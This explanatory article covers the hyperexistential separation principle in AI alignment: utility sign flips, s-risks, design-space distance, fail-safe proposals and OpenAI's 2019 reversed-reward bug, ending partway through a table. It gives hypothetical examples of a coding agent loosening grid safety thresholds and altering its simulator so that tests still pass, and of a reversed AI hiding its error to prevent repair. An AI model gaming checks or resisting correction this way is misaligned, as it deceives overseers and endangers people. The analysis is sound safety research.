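# Hyperexistential Separation: Keeping AI Objectives Far from Their Opposites

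## Utility functions, their opposites, and outcomes worse than extinction

Hyperexistential separation is the principle that an advanced AI's design should be kept far from any design that would leave the world worse off than human extinction, so that no single error can turn a good AI into one that causes such an outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017). He wrote that it "does not seem reducible to other principles" of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend.

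He wrote the article for Arbital, a website its makers intended as a successor to Wikipedia but abandoned in 2017, and he last edited the article on 5 December of that year. In February 2025, the team behind the discussion forum LessWrong worked with MIRI to move Arbital's public pages, including this article, to the forum's site. The article is about a dozen paragraphs long. Like most of what others have since written on the subject, it argues from thought experiments, without measurements.

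The thought experiments describe an AI as an agent with a utility function, and most of them depend on what happens when that function changes sign.

### Utility functions and the minus sign

A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent prefers. An agent is anything that chooses between actions. It often cannot be sure what an action will lead to, so it multiplies the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. This sum is the action's expected utility, and an agent that maximises expected utility takes the action for which it is highest.

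The example in Arbital's *Utility function* has three outcomes, which are no ice cream (utility 0), vanilla (utility 5) and chocolate (utility 8). An agent can choose offer A, a coin flip between no ice cream and chocolate, offer B, vanilla for certain, or offer C, a 30% chance of no ice cream and a 70% chance of chocolate. The expected utility of A is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4. For B it is 5, and for C it is 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, so the agent chooses C. The table shows the results for the same three offers after four changes to the utility function, labeled U.

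| Offer | U | 2 × U | U + 5 | U − 6 | −U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 50% nothing, 50% chocolate | 4 | 8 | 9 | −2 | −4 |
| B: vanilla for certain | 5 | 10 | 10 | −1 | −5 |
| C: 30% nothing, 70% chocolate | 5.6 | 11.2 | 10.6 | −0.4 | −5.6 |
| The agent takes | C | C | C | C | A |

Doubling every number, or adding the same amount to all of them, doesn't change the choice. This holds for any set of offers, because the expected value of a × U + b is a times the expected value of U, plus b, so the offer with the highest expected value stays highest as long as a is positive. The function fixes the direction and relative size of the gaps between outcomes. The step from vanilla to chocolate is 3 and the step from nothing to vanilla is 5, so the first stays 60% of the second after any such change.

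Multiplying by minus one also preserves the ratio, but it reverses both steps, so the agent now ranks A over B and B over C. Its favorite outcome is no ice cream at all, which was the worst on the original scale. An agent with −U draws all the distinctions that an agent with U draws, with the same relative weight, but every preference is reversed. This makes it different from an agent whose function someone has scrambled or erased.

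Yudkowsky uses V for a hypothetical complete and exact statement of what humans value, including what they find worst. An agent that maximizes 2V + 5 has the same preferences as one that maximizes V, while an agent that maximizes −V has the opposite preferences, even though −V is if anything the smaller change to the formula.

Every offer in the U − 6 column has a negative expected utility, yet the agent still takes C as readily as before. Zero on a utility scale is a convention, like zero on the Celsius scale, and doesn't mark a natural boundary between good and bad. In a comment on Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a mirror of Yudkowsky's article, a reader makes a related point about a cheeseburger: to find out whether someone values eating it, one has to compare eating it with not eating it. To call an outcome "worse than nothing", one therefore has to specify which outcome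 counts as "nothing".

According to Arbital, expected utility has nothing to do with the moral theory of utilitarianism, and the formalism leaves open what an agent wants. Arbital also notes that an agent need not store a list of numbers. If the ice cream agent gave chocolate a utility of 8.1 instead of 8, it would rank the three offers in the same order, and an observer could not tell the two functions apart from those choices. Mathematicians have shown, in results called coherence theorems, that an agent whose behaviour fits no utility function must be following a strategy that some alternative beats. This is the usual reason for describing very capable agents with utility functions. The theorems do not settle whether a real AI would hold its objective as an explicit rule, which an error could then reverse.

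### The paperclip benchmark

Yudkowsky defines a hyperexistential risk as a "fate worse than death". An artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's, poses such a risk if it would leave things worse than if it had killed everybody quickly and turned the universe into paperclips. The paperclips come from a thought experiment in which someone builds a very capable AI to make paperclips, and the AI, indifferent to everything else, converts the planet and then the stars into them. It kills people without malice, because it can use the material they are made of and live on.

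Yudkowsky does not argue for this baseline directly, but a comparison later in the article shows why he would choose it. He writes that most simple utility functions imply a rearranged universe that "merely kills us", and that far fewer imply a hyperexistential catastrophe. A goal about paperclips does not refer to people, so it gives an AI no reason to keep them alive in any condition. An AI that kept people alive and in torment would need a goal that picked out such states in some way. The paperclip universe therefore represents the ordinary result of getting an AI's goal wrong, and hyperexistential risk covers outcomes worse than that. Yudkowsky offers no count or proof for this judgement about the range of possible goals, and he hedges it with "or at least it seems this way and we sure hope so".

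The word "quickly" matters in the definition because a drawn-out death for everyone would already be worse than the benchmark. Because the definition compares two outcomes, it doesn't depend on where the utility function's zero is. If one outcome ranks below another under V, it also ranks below it under 2V + 5.

Utility functions also express how much worse one outcome is than another. Suppose a person assigns a utility of 1 to a flourishing future, 0 to the paperclip universe and −999 to some terrible outcome Z (the numbers are invented). A gamble with probability p of Z and otherwise a flourishing future has an expected utility of (1 − p) − 999p, or 1 − 1000p, so the person prefers it to the certainty of paperclips only if p is below one in a thousand. Someone who assigned −1 to Z would accept the gamble at any p up to one half. In this sense, calling an outcome far worse than extinction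 is a claim about which risks one would refuse to take, and it can make very small probabilities matter.

### Existential risk and suffering risk

Existential risk is an older term close in meaning to hyperexistential risk. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) describes existential risks as those that threaten the entire future of humanity. Under the fuller definition Bostrom has used since 2002, an existential risk is one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. An AI that would bring about the paperclip universe poses an existential risk, but not a hyperexistential one, because the paperclip universe is the benchmark that a hyperexistential outcome must be worse than.

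Bostrom classified risks by how many people they affect and how severely they affect each one. His chart includes a "hellish" level of severity, beyond "terminal", but gives no concrete examples of it. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) gives examples for both individuals and the whole world. It classifies a person's death as terminal and prolonged torture followed by death as hellish. At the scale of the whole world, the corresponding outcomes are extinction and a "global hellscape".

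They cite data for the claim that some states are worse than death, at least for individuals. In one survey, most of the severely ill hospital patients who responded rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. They note that these were judgements about possible future conditions, not reports from people living in them, and add that some people in countries with legal euthanasia do choose to die. They extend the claim from one life to a civilisation by analogy.

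Their own term is suffering risk, or s-risk: a risk whose bad outcome would bring about severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. The definition sets a quantity of suffering and makes no comparison with extinction. Sotala and Gloor distinguish several kinds of outcome under it, and some of these need not be worse than an empty universe. To show this they use a simple calculus that scores a mostly happy life +1, never existing 0, and a mostly unhappy life −1. (These numbers score single lives and not whole outcomes. Adding a constant to each would change how populations of different sizes compare, so here the zero does carry meaning, and the authors tie it to never existing.)

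An s-risk can fall outside Yudkowsky's term. The paper cites published estimates that as many as 10^25 minds could live around a single star. Suppose a civilisation of that size flourishes, except that one mind in a million lives in hellish conditions. That makes 10^19 minds in torment, more than a billion for every human alive today, so the scenario is easily an s-risk. But the happy lives outnumber the unhappy ones almost a million to one, so the calculus ranks this outcome far above a universe of paperclips. For anyone who accepts the calculus, the risk is therefore not hyperexistential.

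Conversely, a hyperexistential catastrophe need not be an s-risk. Yudkowsky illustrates hyperexistential catastrophe with Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), in which an AI has killed all of humanity except five people, whom it has kept alive and tortured for 109 years. This is worse than the paperclip universe used as the benchmark, because it lacks the same things and adds torture. But 545 person-years of torment are far less than all the suffering in Earth's history, so the story as it stands does not describe an s-risk.

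Yudkowsky's definition doesn't specify whose values determine whether an outcome is worse than extinction. He describes V as "our" true value function, as though we all shared one. Sotala and Gloor compare several moral outlooks and find that they draw the line in different places. Classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness and suffering evenly, would regret the torment in the flourishing civilisation where a millionth of the people are tormented, but might accept it for the sake of so many happy lives. On the view that no amount of happiness can make up for torture-level suffering, the same civilisation could rank below a dead universe, and an AI that built it would then pose a hyperexistential risk after all. There is less disagreement about the outcomes that matter most to the principle, which nearly everyone would rank at the very bottom.

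In practice, writers don't always distinguish the two terms. Sotala and Gloor cite Yudkowsky's article and recommend the principle as a way to keep AI designs apart from those that would cause suffering. They quote a copy retrieved on 11 December 2017, six days after his last edit, but replace "paperclips" with "[death]" in his phrase about states worse than paperclips. The substitution does little harm, since most catastrophes that fall under one term fall under the other. But V may rank outcomes at the bottom for reasons besides suffering, and an AI that minimized V would pursue those outcomes too.

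### Task AGI and the two dangers

Part of Yudkowsky's advice is for the builders of a Task AGI, an advanced AI that carries out limited orders from its human operators and can complete each one with a bounded amount of effort. If ordered to paint one car pink, it paints one car and stops. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* contrasts it with a "Sovereign", an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own and would need something close to a full account of human values to do so safely. The page suggests that aiming for a Task AGI might bring the problem down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

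Two dangers motivate the principle. First, an AI built to maximise V is one small change away from an AI that maximises −V, so a single error could make it pursue whatever V ranks last. Second, if an AI pursues V correctly but gives in to extortion, the most effective threat against it is to bring about the outcome V ranks last, which could make it more likely that someone does so.

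## The principle: keeping a design far from the worst ones

Yudkowsky's principle is that an AGI's design should be "widely separated in the design space" from every design that poses a hyperexistential risk. Design space is the set of all possible AI designs, and two designs are close together if a small change turns one into the other. A mistyped line, a failed chip, or a false assumption about the AI's training could leave a team with a design close to the one it chose, so the principle requires that none of these nearby designs pose a hyperexistential risk.

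A team that follows the principle therefore tries to avoid mistakes and also chooses a design whose likely mistakes would not lead to the worst outcomes. Yudkowsky describes this as a kind of "Murphy-proofing", after the saying that whatever can go wrong will go wrong. Builders will try to keep the system on its intended course and may succeed, but he expects errors in their reasoning to carry it into neighbouring possibilities.

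### The argument in five steps

The article makes its case in running prose, which breaks down into five steps.

1. Any AI powerful enough to save the world lies close in design space to one that would destroy it.
2. Ordinary existential catastrophes fill a large part of the space around such an AI, so its builders can only try to prevent the errors that lead there.
3. Outcomes worse than extinction are a much smaller target, because an AI has to single out particular, very bad states to bring them about.
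4. These outcomes are so bad that even tiny probabilities of them matter.
5. Builders can therefore keep a design away from the whole region that leads to them, and they should.

Yudkowsky explains the second step with a pocket calculator. A calculator that adds 17 and 17 and gets 34 is very close in design space to one that gets −34. Engineers try to prevent errors, but they don't look for a design that is far from one that outputs −34. That is reasonable, because −34 is no worse than any other wrong answer. They would have reason to look for such a design if one wrong answer were vastly worse than all the others and rare enough among them to avoid.

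The conclusion depends on both conditions. If worse-than-extinction outcomes filled most of the nearby space, builders could not keep away from them. If those outcomes were only slightly worse than extinction, builders would have little reason to make a special effort to avoid them.

### Ordinary catastrophes are close by

Yudkowsky writes that an AI able to do anything "pivotal", his word for an act that greatly improves the world's prospects, seems unavoidably close to one that would destroy the world if someone removed its internal limiters. An AI that can paint one car pink with bounded effort has abilities that it could use without the bound, and the danger here comes from those abilities, whatever the goal.

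One objection is that some powerful systems might have no goals of their own. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) discusses one such proposal, Scientist AI, which would explain observations and answer questions but would not plan or act. Removing a limiter from this system would not produce an agent. But someone could ask it for a plan and pass the answer to a program that carries plans out, and the combination would be an agent. The proposal therefore puts a step, perhaps a large one, between the useful system and the dangerous one, but someone could still take that step.

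Yudkowsky's article doesn't prove its claim that catastrophes fill much of the surrounding space. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves something close to it for a simplified model. In the model, a designer's true reward function gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer can't write down the whole function, so the agent receives an approximation of it, called a proxy. The agent knows its environment thoroughly and does whatever scores highest on the proxy.

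Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two benchmarks. One is the best expected result of an agent that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. Their example is a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The other is the best expected result of an extremely capable agent whose reward function contains no information about the world or the designer's wishes. A superintelligent robot of that kind would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary measure. The researchers set a safety threshold between the two and count any result below it as a catastrophe.

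Their main theorem gives the least information that the proxy must contain if the agent is to reach the threshold:

I ≥ (1/p) × D

Here I is the number of bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward function. D measures how far the threshold, t, lies above q. The value of q is the average result of optimising the arbitrary reward function, plus half its standard deviation. The formula is D = t log2(t/q) + (1 − t) log2((1 − t)/(1 − q)), and D grows without limit as q approaches zero. Attainability, p, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. The theorem uses the most attainable outcome. If p is one in a million, naming one safe outcome hardly helps, because the agent will almost certainly be unable to reach it, so the designer has to supply something like a million alternatives.

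Marklund and colleagues think that no designer could meet this requirement in practice. For an agent that writes code, an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, logs and test results. They suggest that one such record might take terabytes to specify, and a sufficient list of alternatives might have millions or billions of entries. They imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which lowers the outage count, and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The operator can patch either trick after finding it, but can't list all possible tricks in advance.

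The theorem holds under strict conditions. The reward must depend only on outcomes, and the designer must fix it once, before the agent learns about its environment. The designer's preferences must be statistically independent of what is attainable, although real people formed their preferences in a world with particular possibilities. The rewards of different outcomes must also be independent of each other, so that knowing one gives no information about the others. Marklund and colleagues call this last condition a limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups that share a reward and only the groups' rewards must be independent. They argue that p stays just as small, but their argument assumes that all outcomes in a group are attainable together or not at all. A broad group such as "the lights stay on" would be attainable in almost any environment, and the factor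 1/p would then be close to 1.

The size of the bound also depends on numbers that nobody has measured. With the invented values t = 0.5, q = 0.001 and p = one in a million, D is about 4 bits, and the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, roughly the text of one novel. A designer could easily supply that much, although meeting the bound doesn't guarantee safety. The requirement becomes impractical only if q is so close to zero that picking out one safe outcome takes an enormous number of bits, meaning safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare among all those one could describe.

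Where the conditions hold and the numbers are large, the result is stronger than Yudkowsky's argument needs, because a capable enough agent with an ordinary, imperfect proxy causes a catastrophe even when nothing malfunctions.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a theorem that applies to the limiters. They keep an agent near a harmless baseline by penalising it for departures, and one number, λ, sets how strongly it pursues the proxy relative to the penalty. As long as the baseline behaviours are not all equally good, some proxy and some λ make the agent more useful than the baseline, however little information the designer supplies. If the same proxy falls short of the bound in the main theorem, an agent that maximised it without any penalty would end in catastrophe. A single setting can therefore separate a useful agent from a catastrophic one, much as Yudkowsky supposes.

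The model has no measure of distance between designs and does not count the designs around a particular AI. Its results are averages over many possible preferences and environments. It supports the claim about volume in the sense that most objectives a designer could realistically write would fail if a very capable agent pursued them.

### How small the target is

This model allows for outcomes worse than the catastrophes it covers. Marklund and colleagues note that an agent maximising the negative of the true reward function would typically do far worse than one maximising an arbitrary function, but they leave that case aside. In their model, the vast majority of outcomes have a reward near zero, and a few have large positive or negative rewards. An agent with an arbitrary goal usually ends up near zero, in something like Yudkowsky's paperclip universe, and rarely with a strongly negative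 reward.

How rare the exception is depends on the spread of results. If the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.01 (invented numbers again), the chance of a result of −0.5 or worse is at most 4 in 10,000 by Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity strays far from its average. But the model assumes the small spread, so it expresses the small-target claim in numbers without giving any independent reason to believe it, and the claim is still a hope, as Yudkowsky called it.

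Even if the worst designs make up a tiny part of design space, they could still lie right beside the design that someone builds. Goals picked at random rarely have anything to do with people's condition, but the builders of a good AI want a goal that refers to people and to what is good or bad for them, and the worst designs refer to the same things. There is plenty of room away from the worst designs, but builders have to choose a design that is actually there.

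An AI can also cause a terrible outcome without representing it as the worst one, if it aims at some condition of living beings that happens to be bad. *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) describes an AI whose goal specifies human-like beings and conditions meant to be good for them. Because of a programming mistake or a loophole, the conditions are in fact bad, and the AI fills as much of the universe as it can with these beings. This is a near miss, an attempt at alignment that comes close to succeeding but turns out worse than complete failure. Nobody has estimated what share of the goals that mention people would lead to this, but it could be much larger than the share of goals that rank human misery highest.

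Gloor also argues that an AI with no interest in people could create suffering as a by-product of its work. If that is right, some outcomes worse than an empty universe are among those Yudkowsky treats as ordinary catastrophes, which he concedes no design can stay far from. Some people might also build an AI to cause suffering on purpose, and Gloor gives the example of a group that wants to punish outsiders. Separation protects only against accidents, so it would not stop builders who want that outcome.

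### What a tiny probability is worth

Whether to act against a bad outcome depends on how bad it is and on what we would have to give up to avoid it. The earlier example gave a flourishing future a utility of 1, the paperclip universe 0 and a terrible outcome Z −999. Suppose a separated design lowers the probability of Z from one in a million to one in a billion, with the paperclip universe taking its place. Expected utility rises by 999 × (10^-6 − 10^-9), or about 0.001. If the separated design is also harder to control or less useful, and this raises the chance of ordinary extinction by one percentage point at the expense of the flourishing future, expected utility falls by 0.01, which is ten times the gain.

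Someone who puts Z at −99,999 gets the opposite answer, because the gain rises to about 0.1 and the loss stays at 0.01. Yudkowsky doesn't do this calculation. He writes that the remaining possibility "seems worth minimizing further", which is true if doing so sacrifices little. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe, often performance, and they point out that a high tax tempts developers to proceed without the safeguard. In a competitive setting, the size of the tax therefore affects whether anyone adopts separation, as well as whether they should.

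### What "far" could mean

Yudkowsky refers to "an obvious metric on possibilities" but doesn't write it down. His wording suggests that two designs are close if there is a "short path" from one to the other, where the steps are what he calls simple negative miracles, meaning small, unintended changes for the worse. He also moves between design space and "state space", the set of conditions a running system can be in, so the path may include errors in building the AI as well as errors while it operates.

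One way to make this precise, as an illustration, is to treat designs as the nodes of a network and faults as the links between them, where each fault has a probability. If the faults on a path are independent, the path's probability is the product of theirs. The distance from one design to another is then the negative logarithm of the probability of the most likely path between them. Each fault's length is the negative logarithm of its own probability, so the lengths along a path add up. With base-10 logarithms, a fault with probability 1 in 1,000 has length 3. The distance to the hyperexistential region is the distance to the nearest design in it.

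| Route to the worst design | Total probability | Distance by the likeliest path |
|---|---|---|
| One fault | 10^-3 | 3 |
| Three independent faults | 10^-9 | 9 |
| Three faults, which one common cause of probability 10^-5 can also produce together | about 10^-5 | 5 |
| A thousand separate routes, each of three independent faults | about 10^-6 | 9 |

Requiring three faults instead of one makes the disaster a million times less likely, as long as the faults are independent. A common cause can produce all three at once, skipping the intermediate designs. Even a common cause that occurs once in 100,000 cases accounts for nearly all of the risk in the third row. The reasoning errors Yudkowsky worries about can easily be common causes, since one false belief shared by a whole team may weaken several safeguards at once.

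Dung and Mai make the same point about layers of protection. If ten safety techniques each fail with probability 0.1, the probability that they all fail together is 10^-10 when the failures are independent, but 0.1 when they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven general ways of failing and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failure modes, though with notable differences. Their comparison is theoretical and measured no failure rates. There is experimental evidence from software engineering, where programs that separate teams wrote to do the same job did not fail independently of each other.

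This definition of distance can understate the risk when there are many routes. In the last row of the table, a thousand routes of length 9 have a total probability of about 10^-6, although the distance is still 9. Complicated systems have a great many routes, so a builder who checks only the likeliest one may be overconfident. The distance may also differ between the two directions, because random damage is more likely to spoil a good objective than to repair a bad one.

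### Bits, codes and weapons

The distance between two designs depends on which faults one counts, as the calculator shows. Some computer formats store the sign of a number in a single bit, so one flipped bit turns 34 into −34. Most processors store whole numbers in a format called two's complement, where in eight bits 34 is 00100010 and −34 is 11011110. A calculator that uses this format would need six bit errors to turn 34 into −34, but a single stray instruction to negate the result would have the same effect.

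The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of places in which they differ. Designers of error-correcting codes use it to keep valid messages apart. If every two valid messages differ in at least four places, up to three errors can't turn one into another, and a receiver who gets an invalid message knows that an error has occurred. The illustration above reduces to this case when the only faults are independent flips of single bits and every flip is equally likely.

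Engineers of dangerous machines apply the same idea, with more distance where a mistake would be worse. The *Software System Safety Handbook* tells developers to represent the safe and armed states of munitions by patterns of at least four bits. An error in one, two or three bits must not turn the safe pattern into the armed one. The armed pattern must also not be the safe one with every 0 and 1 swapped. If the software detects any other pattern, it has to flag the error and return to a safe state.

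Together, these rules require at least five bits, because two four-bit patterns that differ in all four places are inverses. With five bits, 01010 for safe and 10100 for armed would satisfy them. The *Software System Safety Handbook* gives no reason for banning inverses, but a plausible one is that a single fault, such as a reversed signal, can invert every bit at once, however many there are. Similarly, a single fault can turn an AI that maximises V into one that maximises −V, so a long and detailed description of V does not by itself put the two far apart.

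NASA has a rule for whole systems that no single software event or action may start an identified hazard. NASA's *HR-31* requires space systems to tolerate at least one failure without a catastrophe, and according to its notes, redundancy alone does not meet the intent.

The comparison with AI is imperfect in two ways. Weapons engineers know exactly which pattern means "armed", while AI builders have no list of hyperexistential designs. The weapon software also returns to its safe state when it finds an error, which it does for the 30 of 32 possible five-bit patterns that are neither safe nor armed. An AI with one fault in its objective may carry on without anyone noticing, and a second and a third fault can follow, so distance protects much less if nobody checks for the first fault.

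### Gloor's case for fail-safe measures

Gloor arrives at similar advice by a different argument. His report for the Foundational Research Institute, an organisation concerned with reducing future suffering, begins with how much has to go right for the best future. The right people have to build the AI that gains a decisive advantage over its competitors. They have to know how to give an AI good values, and they need a satisfactory description of what those values are. They might also need to get the AI's decision theory right, meaning its method for choosing between actions, and protect it from many failures that are hard to foresee. If each of these four requirements had an even chance of success, independently of the others, all four would succeed about 6% of the time. (The even chances are invented; Gloor gives no figures.)

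He argues that avoiding the worst futures is easier because it requires avoiding a subset of outcomes rather than hitting one highly specific outcome. He uses "fail-safe" to mean only that, if control over the AI fails, the AI causes less suffering than it would have without the measure. He adds that few others were working on the problem and that people with many different values could support the work.

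This argument relies on builders being able to steer away from the worst outcomes with less control than a good future would require. It does not rely on distances between designs or on the worst outcomes being a small target. Gloor acknowledges that the approach needs enough control to predictably avoid the outcomes with the most suffering. If builders have no control over an AI, avoiding a subset of outcomes is no easier than anything else.

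One of his proposals would give AI designs the safe state they lack. A simpler, less ambitious backup goal would take over if the main goal failed certain safety tests. It is difficult to choose tests that people with different values accept and to make sure the backup takes over in the right circumstances. For early research he suggests "dummy goals", which are easy to program, hard enough to help measure progress, and tolerable if the AI unexpectedly became very powerful. He presents these as preliminary ideas and reports no trials.

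Gloor and Yudkowsky also differ over what counts as an acceptable failure. Yudkowsky's benchmark is the paperclip universe, and he considers a design far enough from the worst ones if it can fail only in that way. Gloor thinks such a failure could contain a vast amount of suffering, depending on what the AI builds and runs. He therefore wants researchers to also compare types of uncontrolled AI and concentrate safety work on those whose failures would be worst.

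## How one error can reverse an objective, and how likely that is

The most direct way anyone has described for a good AI to become one of the worst is a sign flip, an error that multiplies an objective, or one part of it, by minus one. Suppose a team has solved the hardest part of alignment, and its AI's objective is exactly V. The AI predicts the outcomes of each possible plan, scores them with V and carries out the plan with the highest expected score. Then a fault changes V to −V where the AI scores its plans.

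Nothing else in the system changes. The AI predicts as accurately and searches through plans as thoroughly as before. It still knows what people need, what hurts them and how they would try to stop it, because it had to know these things to serve them well. But it now uses this knowledge to bring about whatever V ranks last.

### One hundred units of resources

In an example with invented numbers, an AI controls 100 units of resources and can turn each unit into flourishing, paperclips or torment. The objective V scores each unit of flourishing +1, paperclips 0 and torment −10. An AI that maximises V makes 100 units of flourishing, which scores 100. An AI that maximises −V makes 100 units of torment, because −V scores flourishing −1, paperclips 0 and torment +10. Under V, that outcome scores −1,000.

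An AI that lost its objective altogether and made paperclips would produce an outcome 100 points worse than intended, while the reversed AI would produce one 1,100 points worse. The loss grows with the AI's power. If the reversed AI controlled one unit, the outcome would score −10, and with a million units it would score −10 million.

The reversed AI also has a reason to keep the error. By its own measure, a future of torment scores 1,000 and a future of flourishing scores −100, so it would lose 1,100 points if someone repaired the error. An AI that understood this would try to hide the error or prevent the repair. Before the flip, the same AI had an equally strong reason to guard V, and it might have guarded V better than its builders could. But this protection helps only if the sign is right when the AI becomes capable enough to guard V.

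Only some sign errors lead to the worst outcome. In the example, V is f − 10t, where f is units of flourishing and t is units of torment. If a fault reverses only the flourishing term, the AI maximises −f − 10t, which is highest when it makes neither, so it makes paperclips. If a fault reverses only the torment term, the AI maximises f + 10t and makes 100 units of torment, as it would if the whole function had changed sign.

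In a 2020 LessWrong discussion, one participant gave examples to suggest that most sign errors in a large program would cause ordinary malfunctions. If a forum's sort order is reversed, the worst-rated comments appear at the top, but if the effect of an upvote is reversed, comments that nobody has voted on come first. The same participant imagined an AI with a built-in bonus for trying new strategies. With the wrong sign on the bonus, the AI would avoid new strategies, including any that would repair it or keep people from switching it off, and it would stop working. The claim is plausible, but it rests on a few imagined cases, and nobody has counted how often sign errors have each kind of effect.

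### Why an exact objective is the worst to reverse

Brian Tomasik calls the full reversal "SignFlip" in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. He takes the scenario from Yudkowsky's article, in which a cosmic ray flips the sign of an AI's utility function, and describes the AI spreading through all the galaxies it can reach and filling them with torment. He calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. He adds that the more precisely people specify their values, the worse the reversed outcome becomes, because the AI can find the minimum of those values more precisely.

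A larger version of the example shows the difference. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to arrange a unit of resources. One is flourishing, worth +1. Ten are bad to different degrees, worth −1, −2 and so on down to −10. The other 989, including paperclips, are worth 0. Each AI below puts all 100 units into the arrangement its objective ranks first, choosing at random among ties.

| The AI's objective | Score on V as intended | Score on V after a full reversal |
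|---|---|---|
| Exact: matches V for every arrangement | 100 | −1,000 |
| Vague: recognises flourishing and the ten bad arrangements, but scores all ten alike | 100 | −550 on average |
| Wrong: ranks arrangements in an order unrelated to V | −5.4 on average | −5.4 on average |

The wrong objective produces flourishing only by luck, and reversing it makes no difference, because the opposite of an arbitrary ranking is another arbitrary ranking. When reversed, the vague objective does about half the damage of the exact one. When the sign is right, it seems to work as well as the exact one, but only because this AI never has to choose between two harms. An AI that has to accept a small harm to prevent a large one needs an objective that distinguishes them.

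Tomasik gives the example of someone who, unlike most people, thinks insects matter morally. If that person persuades others, and the builders of an AI include insects in its objective, reversing that objective would give the AI a reason to torment insects.

Another LessWrong commenter argued from the same fact that the probability is near zero, because a reversed AI finds the worst outcome only if everything except the sign is nearly perfect, including its description of human values and its planning. That is a good reason not to expect a sign flip to turn a badly made AI into the worst one. It is less reassuring about a well-made AI, because its builders are trying to meet those conditions, so most of the danger falls on projects that have otherwise succeeded. If one project in ten got V right, the overall chance of a catastrophic reversal would be a tenth of the chance for a successful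 project, which is lower but not near zero.

### Suffering that an AI seeks and suffering it causes along the way

In Tomasik's second scenario, "MisconfiguredMinds", people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with as many happy creatures as possible. The AI tries, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the creatures it makes have slightly abnormal brains. They might have severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Like Gloor's case of the AI with a flawed idea of good conditions, this is a near miss that involves no reversal.

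He expects MisconfiguredMinds to produce far less suffering than SignFlip with the same resources, because the suffering in MisconfiguredMinds is incidental, while the AI in SignFlip optimises for it directly. If misconfigured minds score −1 per unit (another invented number), 100 units score −100, a tenth of the harm that the reversed AI does with the same resources.

The two AIs would also respond differently to new options. If someone found a way to run minds that halved their suffering with no drawbacks, the AI in MisconfiguredMinds would have no reason to refuse it, but the AI in SignFlip would reject it. If a new kind of torment worth −20 per unit became possible, the AI in SignFlip would switch to it, and the AI in MisconfiguredMinds would have no reason to. Suffering that an AI seeks therefore tends towards the worst that is physically possible, while the severity of incidental suffering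 depends on the particular mistake.

How much each scenario should worry us also depends on its probability. With these numbers, MisconfiguredMinds does as much expected harm as SignFlip if it is ten times as likely. Tomasik thinks MisconfiguredMinds is perhaps slightly more realistic than SignFlip, though still too simple. It requires only a small misunderstanding of what makes a mind happy, not a fault in the AI's hardware or code.

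He is unsure whether near misses are worse overall than complete failures. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might know enough about human values to avoid the worst forms of agony, while a paperclip maximiser would not avoid any suffering it caused as a by-product. SignFlip and its close variants could be so bad that they outweigh everything else even at a low probability, but he says he doesn't know enough to hold a firm opinion.

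Tomasik is less worried about cosmic rays than about people who get a sign wrong, as he sometimes did in college physics. He gives a real example from 2016, when John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received an email, supposedly from Google, about an attempt to break into his account. An aide asked the campaign's IT staff whether it was real. A staff member replied that the email was legitimate and that Podesta should change his password immediately. The staff member later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". His reply led the aide to the attackers' link, and they got into the account. Tomasik points out that the reply did harm because it was almost perfect, whereas a correct reply or a string of gibberish would have done none.

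Such slips are easy to make in machine learning. Some programs train a system to maximise a reward, and others train it to minimise a loss, which measures how badly it is doing. Both are plain numbers, so a program given a loss instead of a reward will run normally but train the system towards the opposite of what its programmers wanted.

### The reversed reward at OpenAI in 2019

An error of this kind happened at OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT. One task in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) was to make a version of GPT-2, a program that predicts the next word of a text, continue short passages from books in a positive and happy way. The researchers showed people four continuations at a time and asked them to pick the best. The researchers used these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to give any continuation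 a score, r. They then adjusted GPT-2 by reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earns a high score.

A model that chases the score alone soon stops writing English. When the researchers let it do so in a test, using scores from an automatic judge of sentiment, it produced runs of cheerful and repeated words without grammar. They therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from the original GPT-2, and trained the model to maximise

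R = r − β × K, where K = log(π/ρ)

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a continuation, ρ is the probability that the original model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model in training makes some text eight times as likely as the original does, K is the logarithm of 8, or about 2.1. The average of K over the texts that the model in training writes is the KL divergence, so Ziegler and colleagues call this the KL penalty. The penalty keeps the model close to natural language while the reward pushes it towards happy text.

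During the project, a refactor of the code, meaning a reorganisation not intended to change what it does, introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. According to Ziegler and colleagues, this alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. They don't write out the formulas, but their description fits one flip reversing R as a whole and the other reversing the penalty inside it.

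| What the bug reverses | What the model then maximises | Expected text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | r − βK | Happy and natural |
| R as a whole | −r + βK | Incoherent |
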